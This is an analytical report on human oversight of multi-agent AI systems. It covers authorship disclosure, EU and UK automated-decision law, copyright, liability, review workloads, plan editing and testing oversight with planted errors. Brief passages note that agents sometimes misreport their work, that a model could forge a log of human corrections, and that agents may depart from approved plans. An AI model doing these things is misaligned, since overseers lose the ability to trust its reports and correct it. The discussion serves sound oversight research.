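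More people make design choices that shape the outcome when a team of AI agents does the work than when a single model does. One person may have chosen the rule for counting the agents' votes, another may have paired a strong lead model with cheaper helpers, and a third may have written the lead's standing instructions. Any of them may have affected the outcome more than the director who approved it, and an investigator who looks no further than the director's approval will not find them.

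### Credit, and why people claim too much of it

Credit can go to the wrong person for the same reason. If a hospital promotes an analyst because her agents found a billing error, it may later depend on a skill she never used. And if the agents succeeded because a colleague built a good platform for them, the hospital may overlook the colleague.

In *The Journal of Prompt Engineered (Moral) Philosophy*, which AI models drafted under his direction, the philosopher Michele Loi (2026) thinks that scholars who try to be honest can still underreport what AI did, and so overstate their own part, in four ways. First, nobody knows exactly where "substantial AI assistance" begins, so an author with a career at stake will tend to choose the lower category. Second, authors discount early work. If a model helped to find the argument and the author later rewrote every sentence, the author remembers the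 model's part as scaffolding. Third, authors compare themselves with someone who accepts whatever a chatbot writes instead of with someone who works unaided. Fourth, a phrase such as "AI tools were consulted during drafting" satisfies most journals but could describe almost any amount of help.

Loi expects the problem to be worst for the most important work. A disclosure is permanent and any stigma is immediate, but the author can't know in advance whether the work will matter. The more it might matter, the more the author could lose by admitting how much a model did. This is Loi's reasoning, not a finding, and the incentive depends on where the author works. Alpöge, who works for the company that sells Claude, gave Claude a great deal of credit for the Riemann proof.

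Loi's remedy is a record of how the work came about, in five parts:

- a short declaration of which models the author used and what for
- an index that connects each section of the work to the records behind it
- an account in which the author argues that the record is adequate and admits where it falls short
- process documents, including a log of each substantive revision with the old text, the new text, the model and session it came from, and the reason for the change
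- development records, such as the instructions that constrained the models before they drafted a section

A reader should be able to use these to find where human judgement operated, follow how the ideas developed, and decide whether the author understood and endorsed the result. Loi bases the framework on meaningful human control, mainly its tracing condition. He applies that condition to the text itself, so the author has to understand what the models wrote as well as what they can do. This is much harder for a low-volume director.

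He admits that he endorsed one reading of Sartre as sound without the specialist knowledge to defend it against other scholars. There he was close to Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, who approves a proposal because it is probably good. The record at least lets readers see that he did this.

The models drafted most of the record too, which makes it less reliable. Agents sometimes misreport what they did, and the full transcripts are not in the public archive, although Loi will supply them on request. He requires the summaries to draw on the raw session records and not on memory alone, which helps. He also recognises that a model could invent a log with a convincing number of human corrections. He argues that no single forgery could satisfy every reader, because readers disagree about what good authorship looks like. But a forgery would only have to satisfy the few people who read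 the log. So far Loi has tried the framework only on one paper of his own, and nobody else has assessed the result.

Even a perfect record would not settle who deserves the credit. Loi cites an editorial that lists five views of what makes someone an author: composing the text, having the ideas, directing the work, staying engaged with it, and being accountable for it. A director who writes little of the text usually qualifies on direction and accountability but not on composition. Loi accepts that readers could use his archive to deny that he wrote the paper.

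### How the law tests the claim that a human decided

A legal claim that a human made a decision can affect other people's rights. Suppose an employer has a group of AI agents rank 600 applicants for a job. The person directing the agents would need 30 hours to spend three minutes on each application. She reads the top 40 carefully and rejects the other 560 with one click.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. Such decisions are unlawful unless they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them with safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo,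 2026) links an €825 million fine for Uber to Article 22.

The employer might reply that a human clicked the button. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar defence in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. A woman had failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, passed on negative information about her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. A German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The EU court held that when a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score to her, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally didn't know how the score worked.

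If another company's agents produced the ranking, and a low rank almost always led to rejection, the ranking would very likely count as the decision, whoever clicked afterwards. The ruling applies less clearly if the agents belong to the employer, because the court was concerned with a gap that arises between separate organisations. The question would then be whether one click for 560 people stops their rejections from being solely automated, and it is hard to see how it could.

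Like Douer and Meyer's measure, a test based on how often the human follows the machine can't distinguish careful agreement from rubber-stamping.

UK law sets a more explicit test. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The rule has applied since 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the wider reform as a shift from a general ban with exceptions to permission with safeguards.

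The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says in its draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) that for human involvement to be meaningful, the person should review the decision while the review can still affect the outcome, have the authority and discretion to change it, understand the system's logic and limits, and consider the relevant data. This applies to every decision about a person, so spot checks are not enough. By this test, the director made 40 decisions about applicants and the agents made 560.

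The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers it dealt with thought their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, although the evidence indicated that the tools were making them. In one of its case studies, a manager is trained to review every score but looks mainly at the candidates marked green and only glances at those marked red before rejecting them. The ICO treats the red rejections as solely automated, so the employer must tell applicants about such decisions, let them make representations, and give them a way to contest the outcome and have a human review it. An employer who wrongly believes that a human decided will probably not give rejected applicants any of these protections.

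The draft guidance is also awkward for anyone who relies on a normative agenda. Baum and colleagues put most of the director's work into designing the system and reviewing its decisions afterwards, and neither counts as involvement under the guidance. Design happens long before the decision about a particular person. The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* calls later review "human intervention", a safeguard that applies once an automated decision has been made. Simple rules are an exception. If a business decides which payment cards to accept and software applies that rule, the ICO regards the decision as the human's. A director who has the agents reject everyone without a driving licence has therefore probably made those decisions herself. If she asks them to look for "resourceful" people, the agents make the decisions, because they have to evaluate each applicant.

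This test suits its purpose, because each rejected applicant has an interest in their own case and not in the overall pattern, but it would be a poor test of whether the director controls her recruitment policy. The guidance may also change. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the statutory code that will follow is unlikely to take effect before 2027.

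Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build "high-risk" systems, which include software for selecting job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. A separate article requires the employer to choose an overseer with the necessary competence, training and authority. The ranking software could meet Article 14 even if the director never opened the 560 applications, as long as it gave her a real opportunity to do so. These duties were originally due to apply to recruitment systems from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to postpone the duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products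 such as medical devices.

In American copyright law, a person's control over a work helps determine whether she is its author. Suppose the director also has the agents write and illustrate a recruitment brochure. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology then available, prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the result to make them its author, because a prompt conveys ideas and the system determines how to express them. Entering more prompts or choosing the best of several outputs doesn't change this. The director could have copyright in passages she wrote or substantially changed, and perhaps in how she arranged the material, but not in the rest of the brochure. The transport planner who picked one bus network out of 1,024 would not be the author of the plan either, even though she decided which network the city got.

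Court rulings since then have not settled how much a person using AI must contribute to count as the author. In March 2025 a federal appeals court held in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* that a work must have a human author, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later. But Stephen Thaler had named his machine as the sole author, so the appeals court did not have to decide how much human contribution is enough. A better test is the case of Jason Allen, who says he entered at least 624 prompts to make a prize-winning image. He sued in 2024 after the Copyright Office refused to register it.

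### Disowning the agents

Some laws give people reasons to overstate what the human did. An employer avoids the rules on automated decisions if a human made the decision, and a publisher gets a copyright if a human was the author. The incentive reverses when something goes wrong. A director who claimed credit for every word of a brochure may say the agents acted on their own if it turns out to contain a libel.

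The second claim can be as misleading as the first. She may not have known about the sentence, but she chose to start the agents, gave them access to the company's website, and decided that nobody needed to read the brochure before it went out. She is responsible for those choices even where there is a real responsibility gap for a single outcome.

The Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) quotes an ICO director who told organisations in October that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The regulator suggests that organisations register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions, and expects them to choose deliberately how much autonomy it has. The organisation remains responsible whether or not a human made the decision, and an employer gains little under UK data protection law by saying that no human did, because that brings the safeguards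 into force.

Elish still thinks it reasonable to hold people accountable, because machines can't answer to society in the way people can. She objects that "human error" nearly always means the operator's error and hardly ever the designer's. Blaming the AI agents repeats that mistake, because it again overlooks the designers and the managers who bought the system.

### Liability without control

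It is harder to say whether a director should have to pay for harm she could not have prevented, but there is a good case that she should. She chose to run the agents and takes the profit, while the person they harmed did neither. That person can hardly be expected to work out which of a thousand agents made the mistake. Employers in many countries already have to pay for harm their employees do at work, even if the employers were careful. And if a lack of control were a defence, a director could protect herself by supervising the agents less.

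One argument against holding a director liable for a fault in the system is that she would be paying for somebody else's mistake. Another is that the developer is better placed to fix it. Suppose 1,000 directors use a system with a fault that each year causes one in a hundred of them to do £50,000 of damage to a customer, or £500,000 in all. The developer could remove the fault for £20,000. A director can only stop using the system, which is worth £3,000 a year to her. If the directors alone are liable, each can expect to pay an average of £500 a year, so it makes sense for her to keep using the system, and the fault remains. If the developer is liable, it would save money by fixing the fault.

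The directors could demand the repair themselves, since it would cost them only £20 each, but they would have to know about the fault and be able to take their business elsewhere. The numbers also change if the director is the one who could have prevented the harm cheaply, for example by backing up the database before the agents touched it.

A duty to compensate, like strict moral answerability, need not imply guilt. It can fall on whoever chose to run the agents and profits from them, who can insure against the cost and try to recover it from the developer. Punishment or the loss of a career is justified only if the person had a fair chance to avoid the harm, including enough time and information to use that chance.

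For a business owner who directs her own agents, this means she may have to pay even when she has done nothing wrong. But many directors are employees. The senior engineer with forty changes to approve didn't choose the agents, doesn't keep the profits, and can't reduce the number of changes. Her employer should pay for the website that went down, and should not be able to use her signature as a reason to dismiss her.

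## What meaningful oversight requires in practice

A senior engineer with forty changes to review before lunch is formally free to refuse any of them. That freedom matters only if refusing a change actually stops it, and if she can find out what the change does, knows enough to judge it, has time to look, and won't have the refusal held against her. Recent accounts of oversight include much the same five conditions, but they differ on which belong in the definition and on whether a person needs them at the moment of decision or can use them earlier.

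### What an overseer needs

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and identifies four things a person needs to do it. The first is causal power, meaning some action that would make a relevant difference. A stop button that does nothing gives only a "pseudo-option". The second is epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge to see the risk and pick the right action. The third is the self-control to choose an action and carry it out. Someone who watches a fleet of self-driving cars lacks this if the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning that the person wants to reduce the risk. A racist who oversees university admissions may have the other three but use them to push good applicants down the list.

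Sterz and colleagues argue that causal power, epistemic access and self-control together make a person morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a responsible person with the right intentions.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, start from the tracking and tracing conditions instead, and look for properties that engineers could build into a system. They propose four:

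- explicit limits on where the system may operate, which depend on what it ought to do as well as what it can do
- compatible pictures, among the people and the AI agents, of the task and of one another's abilities
- enough ability and authority for people to act on their responsibility
- links between what the agents do and the human decisions behind it

They add that responsibility should not exceed authority, and authority should not exceed ability. A hiring manager who has the final say but merely signs off on an AI system's recommendations, for example, has more authority than she can use. Her employer can fix this by giving her time and training, or by no longer holding her responsible for the choices.

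Elise Annett and James Giordano work at the US National Defense University, but the views in their paper are their own. In *Losing the Loop* (2026), they define meaningful human involvement as the "sustained ability to understand, allow, challenge, and/or override system outputs", either at the point of decision or earlier, through authority over the design. The "and/or" makes this definition too broad because, read literally, it would include someone who can allow an output but not stop it. However, they also write that involvement must be active and informed.

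The accounts differ most clearly on competence. Sterz and colleagues leave it out of their definition because a competent overseer is someone likely to have the knowledge and self-control that the definition already requires. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues make ability a separate requirement. Their version is more useful to an employer, who can check in advance whether an engineer reads the relevant programming language but not whether she will understand a particular change. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who supervise agents all day lose the skills they need to do it well, and recommend that they regularly do the underlying work without AI.

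Annett and Giordano are the most willing to accept control exercised in advance, so a director who writes a normative agenda could meet their standard without seeing any individual decision. But they also warn that responsibility becomes diffuse when people's authority lies mainly in design and authorisation. The fourth property proposed by Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues partly addresses this problem, since people can at least use a log that links each action to a design decision to identify who made that decision.

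None of the three definitions mentions freedom to refuse without penalty. Sterz and colleagues come closest in their discussion of accountability. They suggest that an overseer who must report every override may let a bad output through if she expects to have trouble explaining the override. Mitchell and colleagues would remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and bar people from giving approvals they benefit from. A director would find the second rule difficult to follow, because she set the agents to work because she wanted the result. For high-stakes decisions, she may need approval from a colleague who doesn't benefit from it.

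### Thirty-six seconds

Suppose a director supervises 50 agents that each take 20 actions an hour, or 1,000 in total. If the software sends her one action in ten, she must judge 100 an hour, which gives her 36 seconds for each if she takes no breaks. That is close to the 30-second limit under which Shaw and Nave's participants hardly ever overrode a chatbot's wrong answer.

| Share of actions sent to her | Actions per hour | Time for each |
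|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 36 seconds |
| 5% | 50 | 72 seconds |
| 2% | 20 | 3 minutes |
| 1% | 10 | 6 minutes |

Doubling the number of agents halves every figure in the last column. Her employer would need five full-time reviewers to give each of the 100 actions three minutes. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, an opinion piece by a database company's technology officer, cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the running costs of one bank's customer-service agent. The estimate is second-hand and covers only one kind of agent, but the arithmetic above makes it plausible.

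Many current systems avoid the problem by running only briefly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which took at most ten steps before a person intervened. It also cites a test of two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, a person had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's, a difference of 96 reviews per 1,000 tasks. Most likely, one system was better at signalling which of its answers were doubtful, so a director who compares systems only on accuracy may pick the one that needs more review.

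More time does not help an overseer who spends it on the wrong checks. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was either correct, faulty in a way that made the checks fail, or faulty in a way that the checks didn't detect. People readily spotted the faults that caused a visible failure. They often missed the silent ones while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not have revealed the fault or misread evidence of it.

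A director may not know there was something to check, because agents don't always mention the assumptions they made. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test for monitoring software. The software searches a long run for consequential choices the user never saw and points to the evidence for each. Such software could help her use her 36 seconds better than she could alone, provided that it finds the right choices.

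*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) finds that approving actions one by one is already becoming hard to sustain. It lists alternatives, including reviewing plans before work starts, having agents report their uncertainty, and flagging irreversible actions.

### Editing the plan

One plan can govern hundreds of actions, so ten minutes spent on the plan may achieve more than ten minutes spent approving individual actions. Dhanorkar (2026) found in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* that software developers already set limits on their agents and plan with them beforehand, as well as watching the work and reviewing it afterwards.

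*How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents AMBIPOM, a tool for editing the plans of a team of AI agents. A lead model divides a question among four agents, which specialise in code, mathematics, web search and common sense. The user sees the plan as a diagram of boxes and arrows and can change it by hand or by typing instructions. Thirteen people from one industrial research laboratory each repaired plans for eight questions, such as the distance between two basketball players' birthplaces. For half the questions, they had only basic tools for editing single boxes or requesting a revision of the whole plan. For the other half, they also had advanced tools for revising a selected part of the plan or automatically merging and splitting boxes.

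The advanced tools made the work feel easier but did not improve it. People rated their mental effort when editing the diagram at 3.9 out of 7 with the advanced tools and 4.4 with the basic ones. But they reached the right answer 63.5% of the time with the advanced tools, compared with 71.2%. In a study this small, that difference could easily be due to chance. People also trusted the automatic edits more as a session went on, and checked intermediate results less as they tired.

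He et al. separately tested how well the lead model revised plans after receiving written feedback. On mathematical problems, plans led to the right answer 84.0% of the time when the model rewrote the whole plan, but only 54.5% when it rewrote just the selected part without seeing the rest. Correcting part of a plan in isolation can therefore do more harm than rewriting all of it. The lead model was GPT-4o, and a current model would probably do better.

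Each question took a little over eight minutes, which is easier to justify for a plan that governs a day's work than for one that governs five steps. The study can't show how much editing helps, because everyone could edit and nobody tried just accepting the first plan. It also doesn't cover agents that depart from a plan after the director has approved it. Mitchell and colleagues report that experienced developers tend to treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent will do.

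### Agents that learn when to ask

Agents could also decide which questions deserve the director's time. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model this as a game with two players. At each step the agent either acts alone or asks, while the human either trusts it or oversees it. The human can change the action or stop the system only if the agent asks and the human oversees. In the main version, both players receive the same reward:

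*R* = −λ × [unsafe action] − *c*₁ × [agent asks] − *c*₂ × [human oversees]

In one experiment by Overman and Bayati, an agent had to cross a grid in which lava had appeared since its training. They set the penalty for an unsafe step, λ, at 50 and the penalties for asking and overseeing at 0.1 each. If a check always works, it is worthwhile whenever the chance that the step is unsafe exceeds 0.2/50, or 0.4%. If the penalties for asking and overseeing were ten times as large, the threshold would be 4%. A director can therefore set these penalties to reflect how much she values her time, and the agent learns when to ask for it.

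Overman and Bayati prove that, under certain conditions, an agent that benefits from acting alone cannot make the human worse off by doing so. When both have the same reward, this is true almost by definition. The difficulty is then entirely in writing the reward, because a harm that nobody listed as unsafe doesn't lower the agent's reward.

Their main experiment used 144 office and household tasks that left something important unclear. In one, the user wants guests to have access to a smart lock, but the agent must find out which guests and for how long. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of the risky steps and 3.9% of the safe ones. Suppose 20 of the fifty agents' 1,000 hourly actions are risky. At those rates, the director would get about 20 questions about risky actions and 38 about safe ones, or 58 in all. She would have 62 seconds for each instead of 36, and would be asked about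 nearly every risky action.

However, another language model stood in for the human in this experiment, and by design its oversight always made a risky step safe. The experiment shows that an agent can learn when to ask, but not that a tired person would give a good answer. The director also can't intervene unless the agent asks. Overman and Bayati chose that rule to study what makes an agent defer, but a working system should let the director interrupt at any time.

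Sterz and colleagues describe a related method for systems that sort cases into categories. The machine proposes a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set has one answer, the machine uses it, and if it has several, a person chooses among them. On some tasks people decided more accurately when they could choose only from the set. But at 95%, the set may lack the right answer in up to one case in twenty, and then the person can't choose it.

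### Steps that nobody can undo

Missing a mistake matters less when the director can correct it later. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) therefore sorts agents' actions into five classes, R0 to R4, by what recovery is possible. By default, its software refers actions in R2, R3 and R4 to a person and leaves the rest to the user's existing rules.

Her approval has to come before the action. If an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls the exchange "notification rather than control". Asking first means the agents may have to wait for her, which creates pressure to ask for her approval less often. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends holding up only the work that depends on the pending action. While she decides whether to approve an email to a supplier, the agents could keep checking invoices but could not record the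 supplier's reply.

Someone also has to classify the actions correctly, and a command can be easier to undo than its consequences. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) notes that restoring a file on one computer does not withdraw a version already released to the public, and cancelling an action does not remove data that someone has copied. Under its rule, the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it needs beforehand.

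Reversibility is also different from importance. Permanently deleting a duplicate photograph is irreversible but hardly matters. If an agent gives a patient the wrong priority, a nurse can correct it with a click, but the patient may come to harm before she does. *Can You Undo It?* therefore treats its classes as an addition to limits based on severity, not a replacement. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, 70.1% of survey respondents reported that they already paid more attention when the work was important or risky.

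Anthropic's testers refused more of the dangerous commands early in a session than late, which is indirect evidence that people would judge requests better if they received fewer of them. *Can You Undo It?* tests its classifier and several recovery procedures, but not whether people judge the remaining requests any better.

### Reasons before approval

Mitchell and colleagues want to make some approvals harder to give. In what they call pre-commitment, the director records her own view before she sees the agents' recommendation. With reasoning probes, the software shows her a question at an important moment, such as what assumption her approval rests on or what evidence would change her mind. They also want the software to offer several options at consequential steps, so that she has to choose between them instead of simply accepting one.

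The case for pre-commitment is that a recommendation changes how people look at the evidence. According to Sterz and colleagues, a judge who first sees a high risk score tends to notice facts that fit it. They cite research in which making people think about a case for themselves partly countered this effect, though people liked the system less. The effect on someone who directs a group of agents is still a guess, because that research was about advice on single cases and Mitchell and colleagues report no experiment of their own.

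A director needs at least a minute to write two honest sentences explaining a decision. She can do this easily at ten actions an hour but not when she has only 36 seconds for each action, so the method works only if something else has already reduced the number of decisions. She can also defeat it by typing "looks fine" every time or by having a chatbot write her reasons, though a colleague who reads a few of them each week would probably notice.

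### Measuring whether it works

The most obvious measure of oversight, how often the director overrides the agents, is hard to interpret without knowing how many bad proposals they make. If she stops 20 of 1,000 proposals, all of them bad, she may have caught every bad proposal or, if there were 100, missed 80. A falling override rate could mean that the agents have improved or that she has stopped checking their proposals. Her own opinion of her oversight is also little help, given how confident participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study were about code with silent faults.

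Planting errors directly measures how many the director catches, because the person who planted them knows the total. Anthropic's dangerous commands were an example. Mitchell and colleagues suggest doing this routinely, and responding to missed errors with a break, a change of task or more training. A useful estimate requires a fair number of errors. If she catches 8 out of 10, her true rate could be anywhere from about 49% to 94%, while 40 out of 50 narrows the range to between 67% and 89%. The errors also have to resemble the ones that matter, because practice on misspelt names won't prepare her to find more serious errors. Somebody must also make sure that a planted error never takes effect, even if she approves it.

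Planting errors to measure how many a person catches amounts to workplace surveillance, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge. Once a manager bases bonuses on the catch rate, people will look for planted errors and neglect the rest of the job.

To find out whether overrides help, someone has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. *ReplayRCA* (2026) does this by replaying agents' runs with and without a supervisor's intervention. Over 87 runs, it scored five AI supervisors on the damage they prevented, minus any they caused. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, prevented a net 29.1 points of damage, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small model, prevented 27.5. GPT-6 Luna intervened in 8 of the 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway. This did little harm in the simulated setting, but a needless interruption could do more in a real office, for example by delaying a customer's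 refund.

All these supervisors were models, but an organisation could test a human director in the same way. It would take a sample of her overrides, run both the models' original decision and her replacement in a copy of the system, and ask someone who doesn't know which is which to judge the results. It should also sample her approvals, since a director who overrides only the most obvious mistakes could be right every time she overrides and still miss most of the errors.

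Neither measure shows whether the agents respond to what she wants. To test that, she can change an instruction and run the same cases again. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but not with the humidity. The director therefore needs to check that the results change when she reverses a priority, but not when she rewords it without changing its meaning. She also has to know how much the results vary when the instructions stay the same. Suppose she runs 200 refund claims twice under the same policy, and 6 come out differently. A stricter policy is having an effect if it then changes 46 results, nearly all of them to refusals, but probably not if it changes only 8.

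### A triage policy, signed and directed

Suppose a hospital manager directs five models that draft a triage policy, the rules for which emergency patients a doctor sees first. A lead model divides the work among four helpers, which search medical guidelines, analyse past visits, write the text and criticise it. On a typical day the department treats 20 urgent patients, who wait 30 minutes on average, and 80 others, who wait 100. The average wait across all 100 patients is 86 minutes.

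In the version where she only signs, the manager writes, "Draft a new triage policy that reduces waiting times." The lead model interprets "waiting times" as the average wait. On Friday afternoon she receives forty pages and a short summary, which gives an average wait of 65 minutes and reports that all five models recommend the policy. The board expects the policy to start on Monday. She reads the summary, finds nothing wrong and signs. The summary leaves out that urgent patients will now wait 45 minutes. The average fell because the other 80 patients will wait only 70 minutes.

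In the version where the manager controls the choices that matter, she uses the same models but first spends an hour with an emergency consultant and a triage nurse. She then writes that urgent patients must not wait longer than they do now. When the lead proposes a plan, she adds a step that tests each draft on last year's visits and reports the results by urgency and age. She decides herself how to balance urgent patients against everyone else. She lets the consultant decide who counts as urgent, because she has the authority to make that decision but not the ability.

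Before she sees any draft, she writes down that she would accept other patients waiting ten minutes longer if urgent patients waited five minutes less. The models then report on three drafts.

| | Urgent patients | Others | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present policy | 30 minutes | 100 minutes | 86 minutes |
| Draft A | 45 minutes | 70 minutes | 65 minutes |
| Draft B | 30 minutes | 85 minutes | 74 minutes |
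| Draft C | 25 minutes | 95 minutes | 81 minutes |

Her rule excludes Draft A, the policy she signed in the other version. The lead recommends Draft B because it has the lower average of the remaining two. She chooses Draft C for the reason she had already written down.

She also tests the process. The consultant plants two errors in a copy of the draft, one of them a children's heart-rate limit in the table for adults. The nurse finds only one, so they check the real tables again line by line. On another copy, the manager tells the models to put the overall average first, and they recommend A, which suggests that her rule had kept A out. For two weeks the nurses follow the old policy and record what the new one would have done, because withdrawing the new policy would not undo a dangerous delay it had caused. The board has agreed to keep the old policy until she is satisfied.

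| | She signs | She directs |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the aim | The lead model | The manager |
| Options she saw | One | Three drafts and the present policy |
| Facts she had | The average wait | Waits by urgency and age |
| Clinical judgement | None from a person | The consultant's and the nurse's |
| Her time | Ten minutes | About two working days, over a month |
| What a refusal meant | Explaining a missed date to the board | Keeping the old policy for longer |
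| If her priorities had been different | The same policy | Probably a different policy |

Even in the second version, she writes perhaps 500 words while the models write 200,000. The models also settle hundreds of details that she never considers, such as the order in which a receptionist asks questions. If that order delays patients who speak little English, she won't see this in her results, because she asked for them to be broken down only by urgency and age.
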